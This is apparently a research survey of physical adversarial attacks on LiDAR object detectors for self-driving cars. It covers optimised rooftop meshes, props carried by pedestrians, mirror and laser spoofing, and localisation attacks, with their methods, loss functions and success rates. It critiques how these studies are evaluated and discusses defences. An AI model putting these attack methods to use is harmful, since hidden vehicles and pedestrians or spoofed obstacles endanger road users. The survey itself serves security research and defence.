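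In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu, Ren and colleagues designed an object that hides a car when it sits on the roof. They wanted one shape that would work on any car in any scene, so they optimised it over thousands of cars from KITTI. This resembles EOT, with recorded scenes in place of random rotations. Each evaluation of the object has four steps:

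1. Fit a computer model of a car to the recorded points, treat its top 20 cm as the roof, and put the mesh in the middle.
2. Send simulated beams towards the mesh at the sensor's angles and calculate where each beam meets a triangle.
3. Add these points to the recorded scan.
4. Run the detector and calculate the loss.

The point where a beam meets a triangle moves smoothly with the triangle's corners, so the attacker can compute a gradient for the corner positions. This gradient doesn't account for the change when a beam that narrowly missed the object starts to hit it.

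The main part of the loss is

L = −Σ IoU · log(1 − s)

where s is the confidence of a predicted box and IoU is its overlap with the true box, divided by the combined area of the two. The sum covers boxes with both values above 0.1. A box with a confidence of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.8 contributes 1.84, while one with a confidence of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.3 contributes only 0.07. The attack minimises this loss, so it concentrates on confident boxes in the right place. A second term keeps the mesh smooth.

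Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, rather than a smooth substitute for the missing gradient, to attack detectors that convert the points into full and empty cells. The algorithm keeps the best of 16 candidate meshes and replaces the rest with random mixtures and mutations of earlier candidates. On a detector where they could also use gradients, the two methods did about equally well.

### Comparing points, voxels and columns

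Tu and colleagues attacked four detectors using the same cars, size limits and genetic algorithm. Two were versions of PIXOR, which takes a voxel grid. One version uses full and empty cells, and the other uses values for the density of nearby points. PointPillar divides the scene into vertical columns and runs a small PointNet on the points in each. PointRCNN takes the points directly and uses PointNet++. The table shows the share of cars that each object hid.

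| Object optimised on | PIXOR, full or empty | PIXOR, density | PointPillar | PointRCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR, full or empty | 77.3% | 66.0% | 8.2% | 20.1% |
| PIXOR, density | 66.4% | 80.9% | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| PointPillar | 54.9% | 38.4% | 57.5% | 28.4% |
| PointRCNN | 33.3% | 33.7% | 20.5% | 32.3% |

The 80% figure in the abstract is for the density version of PIXOR. The same approach hid less than a third of the cars from PointRCNN. Tu and colleagues suggest that this is because PointRCNN generates a box proposal from every point. A nearby car has many points, so the object would have to suppress many proposals. Consistent with this explanation, the attack almost never worked on cars close to the sensor and worked better on distant ones.

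The four detectors differ in more than their input representation, so the table can't isolate its effect. Tu and colleagues came closer to isolating it by giving PIXOR the column representation and leaving the rest of its design and training unchanged. This made PIXOR much harder to attack, which is good evidence that the input representation matters, at least for PIXOR and objects on roofs.

A car counts as hidden if no predicted box has an IoU above 0.7 with the true one, so the measure can count a car as hidden even when the detector has found it. For example, if a detector finds a car 4 metres long but puts the box 0.75 metres too far forward, the IoU is 3.25/4.75 ≈ 0.68 and the attack counts as a success, although a self-driving car would still brake for that box. Tu and colleagues also plot results for other thresholds and report that detection falls considerably.

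The object can also be up to 1.4 metres wide and one metre tall, which exceeds the printing limit of 45 × 45 × 41 cm given in *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR. Tu and colleagues say an attacker could print the mesh, but they did not print it themselves. They used real street scans and simulated the object, its position on the roof and its laser returns.

#### Ordinary cargo and a defence

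Tu and colleagues also started from everyday objects and moved each corner of the mesh by at most 3 cm. An altered couch hid 68.6% of cars from PIXOR, and an altered canoe hid 59.5%. The unaltered couch still hid 23.3% and the unaltered canoe 26.9%, probably because cars with large cargo are rare in the training data.

Training on more unfamiliar cargo reduced the attack's success, as expected if unfamiliar cargo is the problem. Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with random shapes on the roofs of cars, then optimised a new object against the retrained detector. The attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4%. With adversarial training, it fell to 10.8%. Neither defence changed the detector's precision in the absence of an attack by more than 0.6 percentage points.

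### A second look at the rooftop attack

*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack on five detectors, using gradients and several new losses. It measured success as the relative fall in average precision, a score that accounts for both missed cars and false detections. If the score falls from 80% to 60%, the success rate is 25%. The table gives the results on KITTI, with boxes compared from above.

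| Detector | Input | Plain sphere | Attack of Tu and colleagues | One of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | columns | 7.1% | 12.2% | 23.3% |
| PointRCNN | points | 10.2% | 15.5% | 23.9% |
| PV-RCNN | points and voxels | 6.5% | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | voxels | 1.2% | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| SECOND | voxels | 1.3% | 3.3% | 7.8% |

These percentages aren't comparable with those of Tu and colleagues, but the detectors rank differently. PointRCNN no longer has an advantage over PointPillar, and the least affected detector, SECOND, takes voxels as input. The earlier ranking therefore doesn't show that detectors that take points are generally more robust. PointRCNN's rate in 2020 may have been low partly because the genetic algorithm found weaker adversarial objects than gradient-based attacks can.

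The plain sphere is a useful control that few tests include. It degraded PV-RCNN more than the optimised object of Tu and colleagues did. Cheng and colleagues then tested the objects on a dataset from CARLA, a driving simulator, where the sphere was at least as effective as every optimised object on three of the five detectors. Much of the effect there comes from placing any large object on the roof.

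Their real-world test was a small demonstration with a model car and a printed object, and they reported no success rates for it. They also set the reflectivity of every point to zero, although real sensors record how strongly each beam returns and detectors can use this information.

### Tests with real sensors

*OBJVanish* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids printing by having people carry ordinary objects. The method uses a network to generate 3D shapes from text, and searches for a combination of verb, object and position that makes detectors miss the person, such as holding an umbrella above the head. The 13 objects include boxes, boards and folding chairs.

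Li and colleagues tested ten poses on an outdoor test field, with a parked car and a 128-beam LiDAR. An attack succeeded if the detector produced no box for the person or only one with an IoU below 0.1, a much stricter test than the one for rooftop objects. The table gives the success rates. The 32-beam results presumably come from thinned-out scans, since Li and colleagues mention only the 128-beam sensor.

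| Detector | Input | Walking towards the car | Walking across | Towards the car, 32 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | points | 84.6% | 77.5% | 94.3% |
| IA-SSD | points | 90.3% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SAFDNet | voxels | 86.7% | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| VoxelNeXt | voxels | 90.6% | 78.2% | 95.0% |
| HEDNet | points and voxels | 85.3% | 80.8% | 92.5% |
| PDV | points and voxels | 81.6% | 72.0% | 93.0% |

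Again, no representation has a clear advantage. Weather and speed made little difference, while walking sideways and adding beams both helped the detectors.

The optimisation may contribute less than these rates suggest. In a separate comparison, random combinations of verb, object and position succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, against 87.7% for optimised ones. A board in front of someone's body also blocks the laser, so part of the effect is ordinary occlusion. Li and colleagues don't say how often the detectors on the test field missed the same people without props. They acknowledge that the text-to-3D network sometimes misplaces objects, and that the method ignores cameras, which most self-driving cars also have.

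#### Attacking the measurement

Other attackers interfere with the laser measurement and need no information about the network. A LiDAR calculates distance on the assumption that light travels straight out and back. If a beam hits a mirror 10 metres away and bounces to a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the sensor records a point 15 metres straight ahead, where there may be nothing. The mirror's surface doesn't appear in the scan, so mirrors can hide obstacles as well as create false ones.

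*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested mirror attacks on a Kia Soul with a 128-beam LiDAR and Autoware, an open-source driving system, and reported detection errors that led to unsafe driving decisions. *MirrorGuard* (2026) defends against mirrors by checking whether the points in a scan could have come from beams that bounced only once. Training a detector on adversarial objects wouldn't solve the problem, because the false points are already in the scan. *ATLAS* (2026) is a benchmark for related attacks that use external laser signals to add false points or suppress real ones. It applies these attacks to recorded driving sequences and tests detectors that use one scan, several scans in a row, or a camera alongside LiDAR.

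The rest of a vehicle's system may correct a wrong detection or measurement before it causes an accident. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) attacked localisation, the step in which a vehicle matches its scans to a map, by hiding regions of the surroundings. The position error reached 0.28 metres at one point on the route and 0.5 metres at the next, but GPS gradually brought the vehicle back to its path after it left the affected area. For the physical version of the attack, the vehicle had to rely on LiDAR alone.

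*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, gives a similar example from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. One published attack introduces small errors into the detected position of a parked car, so that the victim's driving system predicts the car is about to move. Apollo doesn't predict the paths of stationary objects, so the attack would have no effect on it.
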